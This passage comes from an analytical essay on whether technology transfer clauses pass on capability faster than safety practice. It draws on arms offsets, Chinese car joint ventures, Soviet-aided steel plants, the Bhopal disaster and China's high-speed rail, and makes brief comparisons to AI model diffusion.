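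The four refused technologies are also a rare example of what a recipient does without a transfer. South Korea gained the capability anyway, later and at its own expense. Offset records do not show whether its engineers tested the radar more or less thoroughly than they would have with American instructors, which is the comparison needed to evaluate the hypothesis.

South Korea's demands for offsets continue to irritate the United States, its main arms supplier. South Korean buyers seek offsets on foreign purchases worth over $10 million, according to Yang in *"Demands for Technology Transfer Are Unfair," Says Trade Barriers Report*. In 2025 the US Trade Representative listed the practice as a trade barrier for the first time, although the value of South Korea's offsets had fallen over the previous five years.

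Brazil is the other usual example of success. NewsClick repeats a common belief that the aircraft maker Embraer grew out of technologies that Brazil acquired strategically through offsets. A more recent Brazilian deal included flight testing. When Brazil ordered Gripen fighters from the Swedish company Saab in 2014, the package included work for Brazilian engineers in Sweden, and Saab later opened a flight test centre at an Embraer site in Brazil. Flight testing is a safety practice as well as a production skill, because test crews have to decide what would make them stop a test. The Gripen deal shows that a buyer can obtain this experience through an offset, though an agreement to teach flight testing does not guarantee good judgement afterwards.

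Malaysia instead asked for offsets outside the arms industry. Its students got British PhD places, and its purchase of Russian Su-30 fighters in 2003 led to a trip to the International Space Station for a Malaysian astronaut four years later. Neither would have given Malaysia the skills to build fighters. Spindel argues that indirect offsets like these tend to deepen a buyer's dependence, because the buyer then relies on the seller for more than weapons. NewsClick nevertheless counts Malaysia among the countries with fairly successful programmes. They disagree mostly because Spindel judges offsets by whether they gave Malaysia political leverage, while NewsClick judges them by whether they brought in key technologies or industrial skills. Neither examines whether Malaysian crews or mechanics became more careful.

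Indonesia joined South Korea's KF-21 fighter program at the design stage, agreeing to pay a fifth of the development costs in return for technology and a share of the work. It then fell far behind on its payments, and in 2024 South Korea accepted a much smaller contribution and cut back the technology Indonesia would receive. This was joint development rather than an offset, but it shows South Korea, itself a former recipient, being as careful with its know-how as the suppliers it once complained about.

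Spindel argues that a few buyers succeed because they already have advanced manufacturing. Direct offsets suit only such countries, because a manufacturer will not risk its product on an untested partner. In the early 2000s, for example, Britain formally required foreign suppliers to place work with British companies. By 2012 it could drop the rule because suppliers such as Boeing and Airbus had established production there and would have found it expensive to leave.

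If Spindel is right, transfer clauses move the most capability to the recipients that need it least, which are also the most likely to have aviation regulators and experienced inspectors. Large gains in capability by recipients with little existing safety practice would then be uncommon in the arms trade. They may be more common in AI, where a recipient can gain a lot by copying a file.

Making a part also gives a country influence, even if it learns little about design. After the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, Germany stopped arms exports to Saudi Arabia, which held up British sales of the Eurofighter because German companies made some of its components. Governments that want this influence may be content with offsets that economists call failures. Turkey gave a more technical reason for buying a Russian air defence system in 2019, saying that suppliers outside NATO were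 more willing to share know-how. A supplier that refuses a technology transfer clause on safety grounds may therefore lose the buyer to a competitor less concerned about safety.

### What American companies report

The United States collects more data on offsets than most countries, and the data come from suppliers. According to Spindel, buyers in 2021 required American companies to offset an average of 72% of the purchase price. The companies signed new agreements worth $1.4 billion that year and fulfilled older ones worth $8.7 billion.

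The Bureau of Industry and Security sorts offset transactions into nine categories, including purchases, subcontracts, licensed production, training and technology transfer. The split between them gives a rough idea of what level of capability a buyer could be developing. A purchase need not involve any teaching, a subcontract usually requires the recipient to produce something, and technology transfer can include research in the buying country. But the categories describe what the supplier did, so a company reports a training course in the same way whether the trainees now run the production line or have all left.

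The training category does not separate safety practice from other instruction. The bureau's definition covers training in how to produce or maintain the exported item as well as unrelated subjects such as computing and foreign languages, so a year of supervised engine inspection and a year of English lessons could appear under the same heading. A separate line for maintenance and safety training would be easy to add and would at least show whether buyers ever ask for it.

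The data also come from the companies that earn the credit, which must report agreements worth more than $5 million and transactions for which they claim at least $250,000 of credit. Transparency International U.S., which campaigns against corruption, complains that the government's hands-off approach leaves defence companies to "mark their own homework". Some of the results are also secret. The contents page of the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2016 report to Congress lists an annex that is "Not For Public Release". The newest report on the bureau's website dates from May 2024, although the law requires one every year.

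### Looking for safety in the offset record

Auditors and researchers have chosen measures that suit their own questions, and these seldom touch on safety.

| Source | What it covers | Closest thing to safety practice |
|---|---|---|
| Brauer and Dunne, both reviews | Cost, jobs, development, technology transfer | None in their conclusions |
| NewsClick on India's 2020 audit | Value due, claimed and accepted; type of offset; guarantees | None |
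| PRS Legislative Research on the 2026 committee report | Delivery, type of offset, multipliers, penalties | Dependence on others for aircraft overhaul |
| Spindel | Political leverage from offsets | None |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Value and category of each transaction | Training, which includes maintenance training |

For arms, there is some evidence that clauses move capability knowledge on the "produce" rung, but little on the "design" rung. The audits and case studies give no direct support to the second claim, that safety practice lags behind. The missing data are equally compatible with good and bad maintenance. For example, an Indian company that makes aircraft parts for Boeing may have excellent inspection habits that no auditor recorded, or it may have passed every inspection because a foreign quality engineer was in the factory, then become less careful after the engineer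 left.

The weak transfer of design knowledge also matters for the second claim, because a clause can open a gap between capability and safety only if it transfers capability. Where a supplier met its obligation by buying goods it wanted anyway, the recipient may have learned little about either, in which case the clause caused no gap. The cases worth examining are the minority in which suppliers transferred substantial capability, and researchers know least about those because governments and companies guard them most closely.

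Secrecy makes even simple conclusions about offsets doubtful. CUTS International (2022), a trade research group, counts more than 130 countries with offset policies and concludes that there is too little public data to determine whether offsets work. NewsClick initially could not find India's 2020 audit on the auditor's website or Parliament's. The literature may omit successful transfers because nobody wants to advertise them, and failures because they would embarrass both sides. It is hard to say which omission is larger.

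The most serious weakness of these audits and case studies is the lack of a comparison group. A monograph from IDSA, an Indian defence research institute, argues that offsets did not stimulate foreign investment in India, but a proper test would require knowing how much foreigners would have invested without them. South Korea's success is also hard to attribute to offsets, because a country determined to build its own fighter might have acquired the know-how another way.

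India bought some aircraft with offsets and others without them, through agreements between governments, and the same air force and navy operate both. Researchers could follow the two groups for ten years and compare how much of the maintenance Indian crews can do, how often faults recur and how many accidents happen. The groups would differ in other ways, since aircraft that come with offsets may be newer or more complex, but they would share a military culture and a defence ministry.

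## Statistical studies of joint ventures and industrial assistance

Arms audits lack a comparison group, but two Chinese industries provide one. Between 2001 and 2014, some carmakers had foreign partners and others did not. In 1960, a political quarrel left some steel plants with Soviet machines and training, some with only the machines, and some with neither. Economists have used both episodes to estimate what the recipients gained. They were not studying safety, but the steel data include maintenance records, which are closer to safety practice than anything in the research on offsets.

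### China's joint venture rule

China made about 2,600 passenger cars in 1978. That October a delegation from General Motors visited, and the company's chief executive suggested a joint venture, an idea new to the Chinese officials. The first joint venture opened in 1983. For the next decade foreign carmakers mostly shipped kits of parts for assembly in China, which avoided import tariffs of around 200% on finished cars, and their Chinese partners learned very little.

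In 1994 China changed its rules to limit foreign firms to half of any joint venture, require each venture to set up a research centre, ban assembly from kits and encourage the use of local parts. World Trade Organization rules forbid a government to demand technology openly in return for market access, so after joining, China relied mainly on the ownership limit to obtain it. China lifted the limit in 2022.

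Bai, Barwick and colleagues (2025), in *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading*, tested whether the Chinese partners learned from these ventures. They used surveys by the market research company J.D. Power, which covered nearly every car model made in China from 2001 to 2014. New owners reported faults in nine areas, such as the engine and the seats, from their first 90 days, and rated their satisfaction in ten areas. The 2014 survey had about 110 owners per model.

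Bai and colleagues focus on cars that Chinese firms sold under their own brands. They call a firm "affiliated" if it also had a joint venture with a foreign carmaker. In 2001–2003, affiliated firms' own models had 485 faults per 100 cars, against 348 for unaffiliated Chinese firms and 276 for the joint ventures. By 2014, affiliated firms were slightly ahead of unaffiliated ones, with 123 faults per 100 cars against 133, while the joint ventures had 95.

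That could have happened without help from the foreign partners. All the affiliated firms were state-owned, while many of the others were private, and the government was encouraging state firms to launch their own brands. Most affiliated firms had also made no passenger cars of their own before their joint ventures, so their own cars from before and after can't be compared.

### Testing for inherited strengths

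The solution was to look at each car's particular strengths separately from its overall quality. BMW's joint venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance makes cars with good engines, and Toyota's venture with First Auto Works (FAW) makes cars that use little fuel. If know-how passes to the Chinese partners, Brilliance's own cars should have better engines than their overall quality would predict, and FAW's should use less fuel. Neither a general improvement in Chinese cars nor extra government money for state firms would produce this pattern.

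The test has two steps. The first separates a car's particular strengths from its overall quality:

Score(i,k,t) = λ(i,t) + μ(s,k,t) + R(i,k,t)

Score(i,k,t) is the score of model i on quality k in year t, with the sign of fault counts reversed so that higher is always better. λ(i,t) measures how good the model is overall that year. μ(s,k,t) measures how cars in the same segment s, such as compact saloons, usually score on that quality. The remainder, R, is the model's relative strength. A cheap car with many faults can still have a positive R for its engine if the engine is better than expected from the rest of the car.

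The second step pairs every Chinese firm's model with every joint venture model on sale in the same year and compares their strengths:

R(Chinese model) = α + β₀ × R(joint venture model) + β₁ × R(joint venture model) × Z + ε

Z describes the pair, most importantly whether the two firms are affiliated and whether the cars belong to the same segment. β₀ measures how closely the strengths of unrelated models are correlated, and β₁ measures the additional correlation between related models. α is a constant, and ε is the variation the equation doesn't explain. There are 13,946 pairs of models, including 723 from affiliated firms.

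When a joint venture's model scored one standard deviation higher on a measure of quality, the affiliated Chinese firm's own models in the same segment scored 0.098 standard deviations higher on it than other Chinese firms' models did. The equivalent figure for two models from the same joint venture was 0.584. The resemblance between a joint venture's models and its Chinese partner's was therefore about a sixth (17%) as strong as the resemblance within a single company. Cars in different segments showed almost no such resemblance.

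Bai and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- **Choice of partner.** Foreign firms might have picked partners with similar strengths. But in the 1980s and 1990s the Chinese firms had almost no record to go by, and chance played a part. A Chinese minister who travelled to Germany in 1978 to see Daimler-Benz noticed how many Volkswagens were on the road and visited Volkswagen as well, which led to a joint venture in Shanghai.
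- **Location.** Neighbouring factories might learn from each other anyway. The effect was strongest within a province (0.114) but remained substantial across provinces (0.080).
- **Customers and image.** Partners might design for the same buyers, or trade on the foreign firm's reputation. Household surveys did not show that affiliated cars competed for the same buyers, and the resemblance was no greater where more people knew about the partnership.

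The learning was slow, and the effect appeared only in partnerships more than ten years old. It was 0.145 for joint ventures formed before 2000, with no detectable effect for later ones, including BMW's venture with Brilliance, which Bai and colleagues use to illustrate the idea. The small number of firms is another weakness. When the researchers randomly shuffled the partnerships between firms, about 8% of the shuffled networks produced an effect as large as the real one.

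### How much the rule contributed, and through whom

Affiliated firms' models had 498 faults per 100 cars in 2001 and 375 fewer by 2014. Joint venture models averaged 179 over the period. If partners pass on overall quality at the same rate as particular strengths (0.098), the partnership removed (498 − 179) × 0.098, or about 31 faults per 100 cars, which is 8.3% of the improvement.

The 8.3% figure counts only the extra benefit of being a partner, so it leaves out anything that all Chinese carmakers learned from the presence of foreign ones. It also doesn't estimate what would have happened if China had never imposed the rule. Foreign firms might have brought better technology to factories they fully owned, or might have stayed away. The figure does show that a strict clause, which lasted for decades and put local engineers inside foreign-designed plants, gave the partners a fairly small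 advantage over their Chinese competitors.

Very little of the know-how was transferred through patents. Of 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the Chinese car industry between 2001 and 2019, only 27 came from a joint venture. People seem to have mattered more, as the theory of tacit knowledge predicts. Bai and colleagues used LinkedIn profiles to trace job changes and found that 27% of the workers who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker went to its affiliated firm, compared with the 9% expected by chance. They estimate that worker movement accounts for 34% of the effect and shared parts suppliers for 14%. These are correlations, and LinkedIn covers only some workers.

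Both channels could also spread safety improvements. An inspector who changes jobs brings the habit of checking welds, and a supplier that makes brakes for Volkswagen can sell similar ones to Volkswagen's partner. But buying safety technology may not spread safety practices, because a carmaker can install good brakes without learning how to investigate a brake failure.

### Safety in the car data

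The surveys include some questions about safety. The "driving experience" faults include parking brakes that fail to hold the car, and owners also rated "visibility and driving safety". However, Bai and colleagues pooled all the qualities in their main estimates and reported no separate result for safety, either in the article or in its appendices. They give only average scores:

| Measure | Year | Joint ventures | Affiliated Chinese firms | Unaffiliated Chinese firms |
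|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine faults per 100 cars | 2003 | 38.0 | 74.8 | 44.4 |
| | 2014 | 18.6 | 21.5 | 25.2 |
| Driving-experience faults per 100 cars | 2003 | 66.6 | 102.1 | 77.9 |
| | 2014 | 20.3 | 25.8 | 27.3 |
| Rating for visibility and driving safety | 2003 | 32.0 | 30.6 | 31.0 |
| | 2014 | 72.2 | 69.5 | 69.1 |

In 2003 affiliated firms had nearly twice as many engine faults as the joint ventures, but by 2014 they had only 16% more. The excess in driving-experience faults fell from 53% to 27%. The engine gap narrowed more, but it was larger to begin with, and the driving-experience category covers much more than brakes. Safety ratings more than doubled for every group, probably because the questionnaire changed, so only comparisons within a year are very informative. Affiliated firms' ratings went from 4.4% below the joint ventures' to 3.7% below, while unaffiliated firms' ratings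 went from 3.1% below to 4.3% below. These changes are tiny, and the 2003 average for each group of Chinese firms comes from only four models.

A researcher could use the same data to better test whether, in one industry, a joint venture rule spreads safe design as well as it spreads other know-how. This would mean rerunning the second step with a term for the safety questions to see whether partners inherited strength in safety more weakly than strength in engines.

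### Crash tests

Owners can report slipping brakes but not how a car will crumple in a collision, which crash tests measure directly. Chinese cars did badly in the early tests. In 2005 the German motoring club ADAC tested the Landwind, an off-road vehicle from the Jiangling group, and called the result the worst in its twenty years of crash testing. In 2007 it gave the Brilliance BS6, a saloon, one star out of five. Jiangling had worked with Isuzu and Ford, and Brilliance had been BMW's partner since 2003.

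Both groups could build a car that ran well enough to export but not one that protected its driver. This seems to fit the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence because the BS6 was designed before the partnership with BMW. And if partners need more than ten years to pass on their strengths, four years was too short to pass on skills in either engines or crash protection.

Chinese cars then improved quickly. In 2013, the Qoros 3 earned five stars from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme. Qoros was a joint venture between the Chinese carmaker Chery and Israel Corporation, an investment company, and it got much of its engineering from experienced European staff and suppliers. In 2022, models from BYD and Great Wall, both of which Bai and colleagues class as unaffiliated, also earned five stars. A Chinese firm could evidently learn to build a crashworthy car without partnering with a foreign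 carmaker.

Crash protection may have caught up because testing provides feedback that safety work usually lacks. A carmaker can crash a prototype, see what failed and try again, and a bad public score reduces its sales. China began its own crash-test programme in 2006. This feedback makes crash protection an unusually favourable case for catching up. Star ratings also measure the car rather than the company, which can design a strong passenger cell and still be slow to recall cars with faulty airbags.

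### Learning to build and learning to design

*Learning through the International Joint Venture* (Nam, 2011) concluded that Chinese partners in car joint ventures gained production skills but much less of the ability to design and develop a car. India's offsets similarly improved machining but brought little progress in design.

Howell (2018), in *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption*, studied how carmakers responded when China tightened its fuel-economy standards. They could comply by developing better technology or by selling less powerful cars. Chinese firms tended to sell less powerful, cheaper and lower-quality cars, and firms with joint ventures cut quality and price more than firms without them. This may be because a state-owned company with steady income from its partner's models has little need to develop its own.

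Howell's result is compatible with a recipient inheriting some of BMW's or Toyota's strengths, because copying a good engine is easier than redesigning one when the rules change. The result matters for safety because a new hazard can also require a redesign. A recipient that has learned only to build its partner's product may have to wait for the partner to fix the hazard.

### Soviet machines, with and without training

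In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build huge industrial complexes, known as the 156 Projects although the final number was 139. China had asked for the help and had to pay for it, partly with a Soviet loan. Each project's plan included modern machines and about three years of training by Soviet experts. The agreement was between allied governments and was not a condition of market access, but the package resembles what many buyers request through technology transfer clauses.

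*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) followed 304 steel plants from 20 of these complexes between 1949 and 2000. The machines and experts arrived late, and in July 1960, as the alliance collapsed, the Soviet Union withdrew its experts and stopped deliveries. By then 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 had received only machines, and 115 had received neither and kept using old Chinese equipment.

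Chance seems to have played a large part in which complexes received Soviet equipment and training. Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were each supposed to get a copy of the same Soviet blast furnace plant, but a fire in the Soviet Union destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan. The Soviet team reached China late, partly because its translators needed longer than planned to learn Chinese, and it had trained workers only at Baotou when Moscow recalled it. An American specialist who visited in the early 1960s described systematic quality control at Baotou. At Tangshan he saw workers "copying Soviet designs and products without thinking", with many flawed products and a lot of scrap.

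Giorcelli and Li estimated the effects with this equation:

Outcome(i,t) = α(i) + θ(t) + Σ β(τ) × Machines(i,τ) + Σ γ(τ) × Training(i,τ) + ε

α(i) removes permanent differences between plants, and θ(t) removes whatever affected all of them in a given year. β(τ) is the effect of the machines τ years after they arrived, compared with plants that received neither. γ(τ) is the additional effect of training. Since no plant received training without machines, the equation cannot show what training would have done by itself.

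| Outcome | Machines only, compared with neither | Machines and training, compared with machines only |
|---|---|---|
| Steel output | 12% higher after 7 years, no detectable difference after 20 | 8% higher after 2 years, 19% after 20, 49% after 40 |
| Planned maintenance as a share of all maintenance jobs | No detectable change | Up by 0.15 after 5 years and 0.30 after 20 |
| Unexpected machine downtime | No detectable change | Lower from year 5 |
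| Steel that customers rejected as defective | No detectable change | 6% lower after 5 years, 19% after 20 |

Productivity followed the same pattern as output. The trained plants became more productive than the others partly because they could replace the Soviet machines when they became obsolete. By the late 1960s, steelmakers elsewhere were casting metal continuously instead of pouring it into separate moulds, and the trained plants were far more likely to adopt the new furnaces. They also opened their own schools for technicians, so the teaching continued long after the Soviet experts left. On the capability ladder, they moved beyond operating the equipment to modifying and developing it.

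### What the Soviet experts taught

The engineers' courses covered mathematics, physics, chemistry and planning. Supervisors learned statistics, quality control and how to manage workers. Soviet experts showed plant staff how to sample molten metal systematically, which cut the time to determine its composition from 50 minutes to two. They also required outgoing workers to inspect their machines thoroughly and hand them over in good condition, so that the next shift could begin at once.

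That handover was meant to serve production, but it is also a safety practice, because workers who inspect a crane every eight hours will find some of the frayed cables before they snap. The same applies to preventive maintenance, which means repairing a machine on schedule instead of waiting for it to break. In the contractor model, these are tasks where work on safety makes production easier, so a recipient whose government wants more steel has a strong reason to keep doing them.

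The plants that received only new machines are therefore the best statistical evidence so far that safety practice can lag behind capability. For several years, the new machines let them make more steel than plants with old equipment, but the share of maintenance they did in advance was no larger and they had about as much unexpected downtime. The gap between output and maintenance later closed only because the extra output disappeared, without maintenance catching up.

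In the plants that also had training, capability and maintenance improved together. Their output was 8% ahead after two years. Maintenance was no different after one year but clearly better after five, so any delay lasted a few years at most. This suggests that a transfer of know-how does not have to outpace good practice, that the contents of the agreement matter, and that a supplier who sends experienced people will spread some safety practice even when the aim is production.

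However, training that improved practice also increased capability, and it produced by far the larger and more lasting gain in output. A supplier worried about what a recipient might do with a technology could not count on training to make the transfer safer overall.

The decline of the plants that received Soviet machines without training may not be a good guide to AI either. Their furnaces went out of date, and in a closed economy the plants struggled to replace them. A recipient of an AI model can download a better open-weight model when one appears, so it may keep a capability without ever developing the routines for it.

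### How far to trust the steel results

The comparison depends on the three groups being alike before the transfers. Giorcelli and Li found that they had similar output, workforces and distance from coal, and that their output had followed similar trends for five years. The government did not later give one group more raw materials or loans. Planners would have struggled to direct Soviet help to the most promising plants, because each plant was a copy of a particular Soviet factory and the experts had learned to work only with that factory's equipment.

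The data are less reassuring because they come from annual reports by state-owned plants in a planned economy, where managers had reasons to exaggerate. Giorcelli and Li reply that the reports were for internal use, that others in the industry checked them, and that customers could see how much steel arrived. This defends the output figures better than the maintenance records, which customers could not verify. A plant whose Soviet-trained supervisors knew how to keep a maintenance log might also have recorded more planned maintenance without doing much more of it.

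The *American Economic Review* has retracted *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers* (Giorcelli, 2019), so it cannot count as evidence here. The article had seemed to support the same conclusion, reporting that Italian firms whose managers trained in the United States in the 1950s performed better for at least fifteen years, while the gains from new American machines levelled off.

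The steel study has the same lead author as the Italian study and still cites it. That does not make the steel results wrong, since they use different data, and Giorcelli and Li have posted their data and code. But the two studies no longer corroborate each other. Until independent researchers have reanalyzed the steel data, the finding that the effects of training outlasted those of machines deserves more confidence than the exact 49% figure after 40 years.

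The Soviet Union also had safety problems of its own. According to Giorcelli and Li, pressure to produce beyond capacity caused several accidents on the Soviet side, and fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment meant for China. Chinese trainees could have learned the Soviet tolerance for overloaded machines along with Soviet inspection routines. Even a transfer that brings a recipient fully up to its supplier's safety standard can therefore leave the recipient unsafe.

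### Productivity and quality as substitutes for safety data

Neither study's main results include injuries or accidents, so any conclusion about safety depends on how closely safety tracks what the studies measured. That relationship varies from one practice to another.

Quality is a reasonable guide to careful workmanship. A carmaker that cuts its faults from 485 to 123 per 100 cars has probably improved its inspection, and some of the faults it removed would have been dangerous. But surveys of owners are likely to miss the worst safety failures, because those are rare. If a brake defect affects one car in 10,000, a survey of 110 owners has about a 1% chance of including an affected car. The surveys also cover only faults that affect customers, so they don't show whether workers in the paint shop have proper ventilation.

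Economists calculate productivity as the output that remains after they account for workers, machines and materials. It is a poorer guide to safety, because a plant can raise it by skipping inspections. A steelworks with a 49% lead in output could be very safe, or its managers could be ignoring burns.

Preventive maintenance is the most useful measure because it records what staff did before a failure. But it covers only the safety practices that pay for themselves through production gains. None of these figures show whether a worker at Baotou could report a near miss without punishment, or whether a foreman would delay a pour to check a ladle.

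A drop in unexpected downtime may mean fewer accidents, because explosions and spills of molten metal stop production. But it may also mean that supervisors are halting furnaces less often when a gauge looks wrong, since those precautionary stops count as unexpected downtime too.

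## Accident investigations and accident records

When a plant explodes or a train crashes, investigators reconstruct details that factory statistics leave out, such as who noticed the odd gauge reading and why nobody stopped work. Accident reports are therefore the most direct evidence of safety practice in industries that received foreign technology. But it is hard to attribute an accident to a technology transfer clause, because a disaster at a plant the clause helped create may have had unrelated causes.

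### India's conditions and the Bhopal plant

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical used to make pesticides, escaped from a storage tank at a pesticide plant in the Indian city of Bhopal. Estimates of how many people died within days range from about 2,000 to more than 8,000. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of this subsidiary, and Indian investors, including the government, owned the rest.

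The shared ownership was government policy. *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008) describes how India at first wanted foreign technology at the lowest possible cost, with licence fees for no more than five years. Foreign companies refused, so the government settled for requiring them to share ownership of their subsidiaries with Indians and train Indians in every aspect of the business. They also needed a state licence for any operation that used foreign technology, and the government decided which foreign specialists they could employ and for how long. These laws imposed many of the requirements found in offset contracts.

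From 1969 the Bhopal plant only diluted and packaged concentrated chemicals, but in 1975 the company obtained a licence to make up to 5,000 tons of the pesticide carbaryl by a process that used methyl isocyanate (MIC). Union Carbide reviewed the costs in 1981 and suggested importing the MIC instead. The government refused because it had approved the project to get local production. It also set a deadline of January 1985 for ending imports of another ingredient, alpha-naphthol.

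Under a 1973 design transfer agreement, Union Carbide supplied the process designs for the Bhopal plant. According to *Bhopal* (Ayres and Rohatgi, 1987), the Indian arm of a London engineering firm turned this "design package" into detailed plans, and Indian companies built the plant with Indian materials. (Rohatgi was running a government laboratory in Bhopal at the time of the accident.) India got more from this deal than from most of its later arms offsets because local engineers did real design work around a foreign process. But the arrangement also blurred responsibility, and Union Carbide later argued in court that Indians had designed, built and run the plant.

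### The safety knowledge that reached Bhopal

Union Carbide did send safety knowledge. Its manuals specified how to store methyl isocyanate (MIC) and warned that water in a tank would cause a reaction that might start slowly but would become violent. The first operators had at least two years of college science and six months of company training. The first managers and supervisors of the MIC unit trained at Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia.

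By December 1984 little of this was still protecting anybody.

| What Union Carbide specified or provided | Position on the night of the accident |
|---|---|
| Refrigeration to keep MIC near 0°C, and always below 15°C | Switched off months earlier; the tanks were at about 20°C |
| A spare tank | It already held some MIC, and nobody opened the valve to it |
| A scrubber to neutralise escaping gas | Out of use, and the operator could not get its caustic soda to flow |
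| A flare to burn escaping gas | Out of service, with a corroded length of pipe missing |
| Three supervisors and twelve workers per shift in the MIC unit | One supervisor and six workers |
| Supervisors with training in West Virginia | Many had left for better jobs |

The accident began while workers were washing out pipes, a routine job. Nobody had inserted a slip blind, a metal disc that seals off the rest of the system. In the generally accepted account, water ran back through faulty or open valves into a tank of MIC. Workers noticed the gas at about 11:30 p.m., but small leaks were common, and the supervisor decided to deal with this one after the tea break. About an hour later, the pressure in the tank forced open its safety valve.

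Three Union Carbide experts who visited in 1982 had foreseen this, or something close to it. They reported that workers were cleaning filters without inserting slip blinds, and that leaking valves could make this dangerous. Ayres and Rohatgi could not establish what the plant did about the report, though its works manager said the plant had made all the recommended improvements. The experts themselves do not seem to have been very alarmed. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* (Eckerman and Børsen, 2018) counts 61 hazards in the 1982 audit, 30 of them major, but the auditors concluded that none required immediate correction.

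Union Carbide could not have taught some of the missing knowledge because it lacked that knowledge itself. After the accident, with another tank of MIC still on the site, neither Union Carbide nor the German manufacturer Bayer knew for certain of a substance that would stop the reaction. The plant's designers had also not imagined a leak of this size. The gas came out 33 metres above the ground, but the water jets meant to knock it down reached only 12 to 15 metres. Ayres and Rohatgi think the flare would have caused a violent explosion if anyone had managed to light it.

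The company kept other knowledge from the people who needed it. Nobody had told the city authorities that breathing through a wet cloth gives some protection against MIC. Ayres and Rohatgi estimate that a loudspeaker van telling residents to do this would have saved hundreds or thousands of lives. The plant switched off its public siren after about five minutes, apparently to avoid causing alarm. Ayres and Rohatgi suggest that Union Carbide may also have been guarding information about MIC from competitors.

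### Rival explanations for Bhopal

Eckerman and Børsen place most of the blame on Union Carbide, along with the Indian and state governments. They note that Union Carbide made carbaryl without MIC until 1973, then switched to the more hazardous MIC process for economic reasons. They also criticise the company for storing MIC at Bhopal in large tanks for long periods, with undersized safety equipment. When the plant lost money, an Indian manager with orders to cut costs replaced the American one and cut safety. Union Carbide inspected its American and European plants every year but its other plants only every second year.

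Ayres and Rohatgi are more sympathetic to the parent company. They accept that it almost certainly pressed its subsidiary to cut losses, but doubt that anyone in America specified how. Only one of the subsidiary's directors was based in the United States, and none was a technical expert. They also dismiss the complaint that Bhopal lacked the computerised warning system Union Carbide reportedly had in West Virginia, because electronics were less reliable in Bhopal's humidity and with its erratic power supply.

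Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker sabotaged the tank by running water directly into it. That would explain how the reaction started, but not why the refrigeration was off or why the scrubber and flare were out of use.

India's conditions could have contributed in several ways. The most direct is the refusal to allow imports of MIC, but this explains less than it seems to because the plant was not making any MIC that night. The leak came from storage, which a plant that imported MIC would also have needed. Imports might still have been safer if they had come in drums, which Ayres and Rohatgi consider a much better way to store MIC, but the government's demand for local production did not require large tanks.

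The ownership rule left Union Carbide with a majority, so the company kept the power to overrule its subsidiary. The limits on foreign specialists may have mattered more. No American advisers lived at the site after 1982, and a resident adviser might have objected when the refrigeration was turned off. However, Union Carbide was by then discussing the sale of the plant, which had no prospect of making money, so it had its own reason not to keep expensive Americans there.

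Capability did not clearly run ahead of safety at Bhopal either. The unit for making alpha-naphthol failed soon after its completion in 1978. The company spent $2 million rebuilding it, and it failed again in 1981. By the autumn of 1984 the plant was running at about a fifth of its capacity. A plant this bad at production fits the hypothesis only in a narrow sense. Its staff could make and store enough MIC to kill thousands of people but could not keep it safe.

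Government inspection was the weakest layer of safety practice. The state had 15 inspectors for 8,000 factories. Each was supposed to visit more than 400 a year, travelling by public transport, and the inspectors considered the Union Carbide plant a model of safety. Nothing in the design transfer agreement could have changed that. India had written rules that brought in hazardous processes without building a regulator that could supervise them. This is the best argument for giving its industrial policy part of the blame.

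The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) cites a finding that safety equipment and procedures at Bhopal were well below those at Institute. But the supplier's own standards were not especially high either. In 1985, soon after Union Carbide restarted production at Institute, a leak of another chemical there put about 100 people in hospital. The order of events at Bhopal suggests that cost-cutting was the main cause. Most of the safeguards in the table existed when the MIC unit opened and disappeared as the plant lost money, which could have happened under any owner.

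### China's exchange of market access for trains

China began developing its own fast electric trains in 1998, and one of them reached 321.5 km/h in 2002. The railways minister, Liu Zhijun, then shelved them. *End of the high-speed myth?*, by Lu, Shen and Zhu, describes how Liu turned to manufacturers from Japan, Germany, France and Canada and offered them "technology for market", which meant they could sell trains to the world's largest customer if they shared their designs and manufactured with Chinese partners. Three years after the first imports in 2004, Liu announced that Chinese firms had mastered nine core and supporting technologies and that 70% of the trains' components came from China.

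This transfer of capability worked extremely well. Knowledge at Wharton's *China's Awkward Quest for Bullet Train Technology* points out that China needed only seven years to build the world's largest high-speed network. The suppliers benefited less: by 2013, according to Fortune's *Did China steal Japan's high speed train?* (2013), Japanese and European firms were competing against their former Chinese partners for contracts inside and outside China.

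The speed of the programme worried some of the foreigners who worked on it. In December 2010 Liu rode in a train's cab during a trial that reached 486.1 km/h, and reportedly ordered the driver to hold the maximum speed while a foreign engineer pleaded with them to slow down. The engineer could offer the supplier's safety judgement but had no authority to stop the test.

### The signal failure at Wenzhou

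On 23 July 2011, a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. One train was a version of a model from the Canadian company Bombardier, and the other was a version of a model from Kawasaki of Japan. Neither train's design caused the collision.

Chinese railways, like most others, divide the track into sections, each with an electric circuit that detects whether a train is there. At Wenzhou South station, LKD2-T1 control equipment used this information to set the signals. Such equipment should fail safe, treating the track as occupied if it breaks. That evening lightning burned out fuses in the LKD2-T1, and it kept showing one section of track as clear whether or not a train was on it.

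When the first train, D3115, entered the section, its onboard protection system stopped it. The driver needed more than seven minutes to override the system and get moving again. Li, Tang and colleagues report in *A Hybrid Human and Organisational Analysis Method for Railway Accidents* that he called the dispatcher six times in that period and could not get through. The dispatcher, who was handling at least eight other trains in the storm, saw an empty track on the screen and sent the second train, D301, after the first. When D3115 reached the next section, where the circuits worked, it reappeared on the screen. China Real Time Report's *Wenzhou's Black Box* (2011), a Wall Street Journal account of the official inquiry, describes a dispatcher trying to warn the second driver. Less than half a minute later D301, with its emergency brakes on, hit D3115 at 99 km/h.

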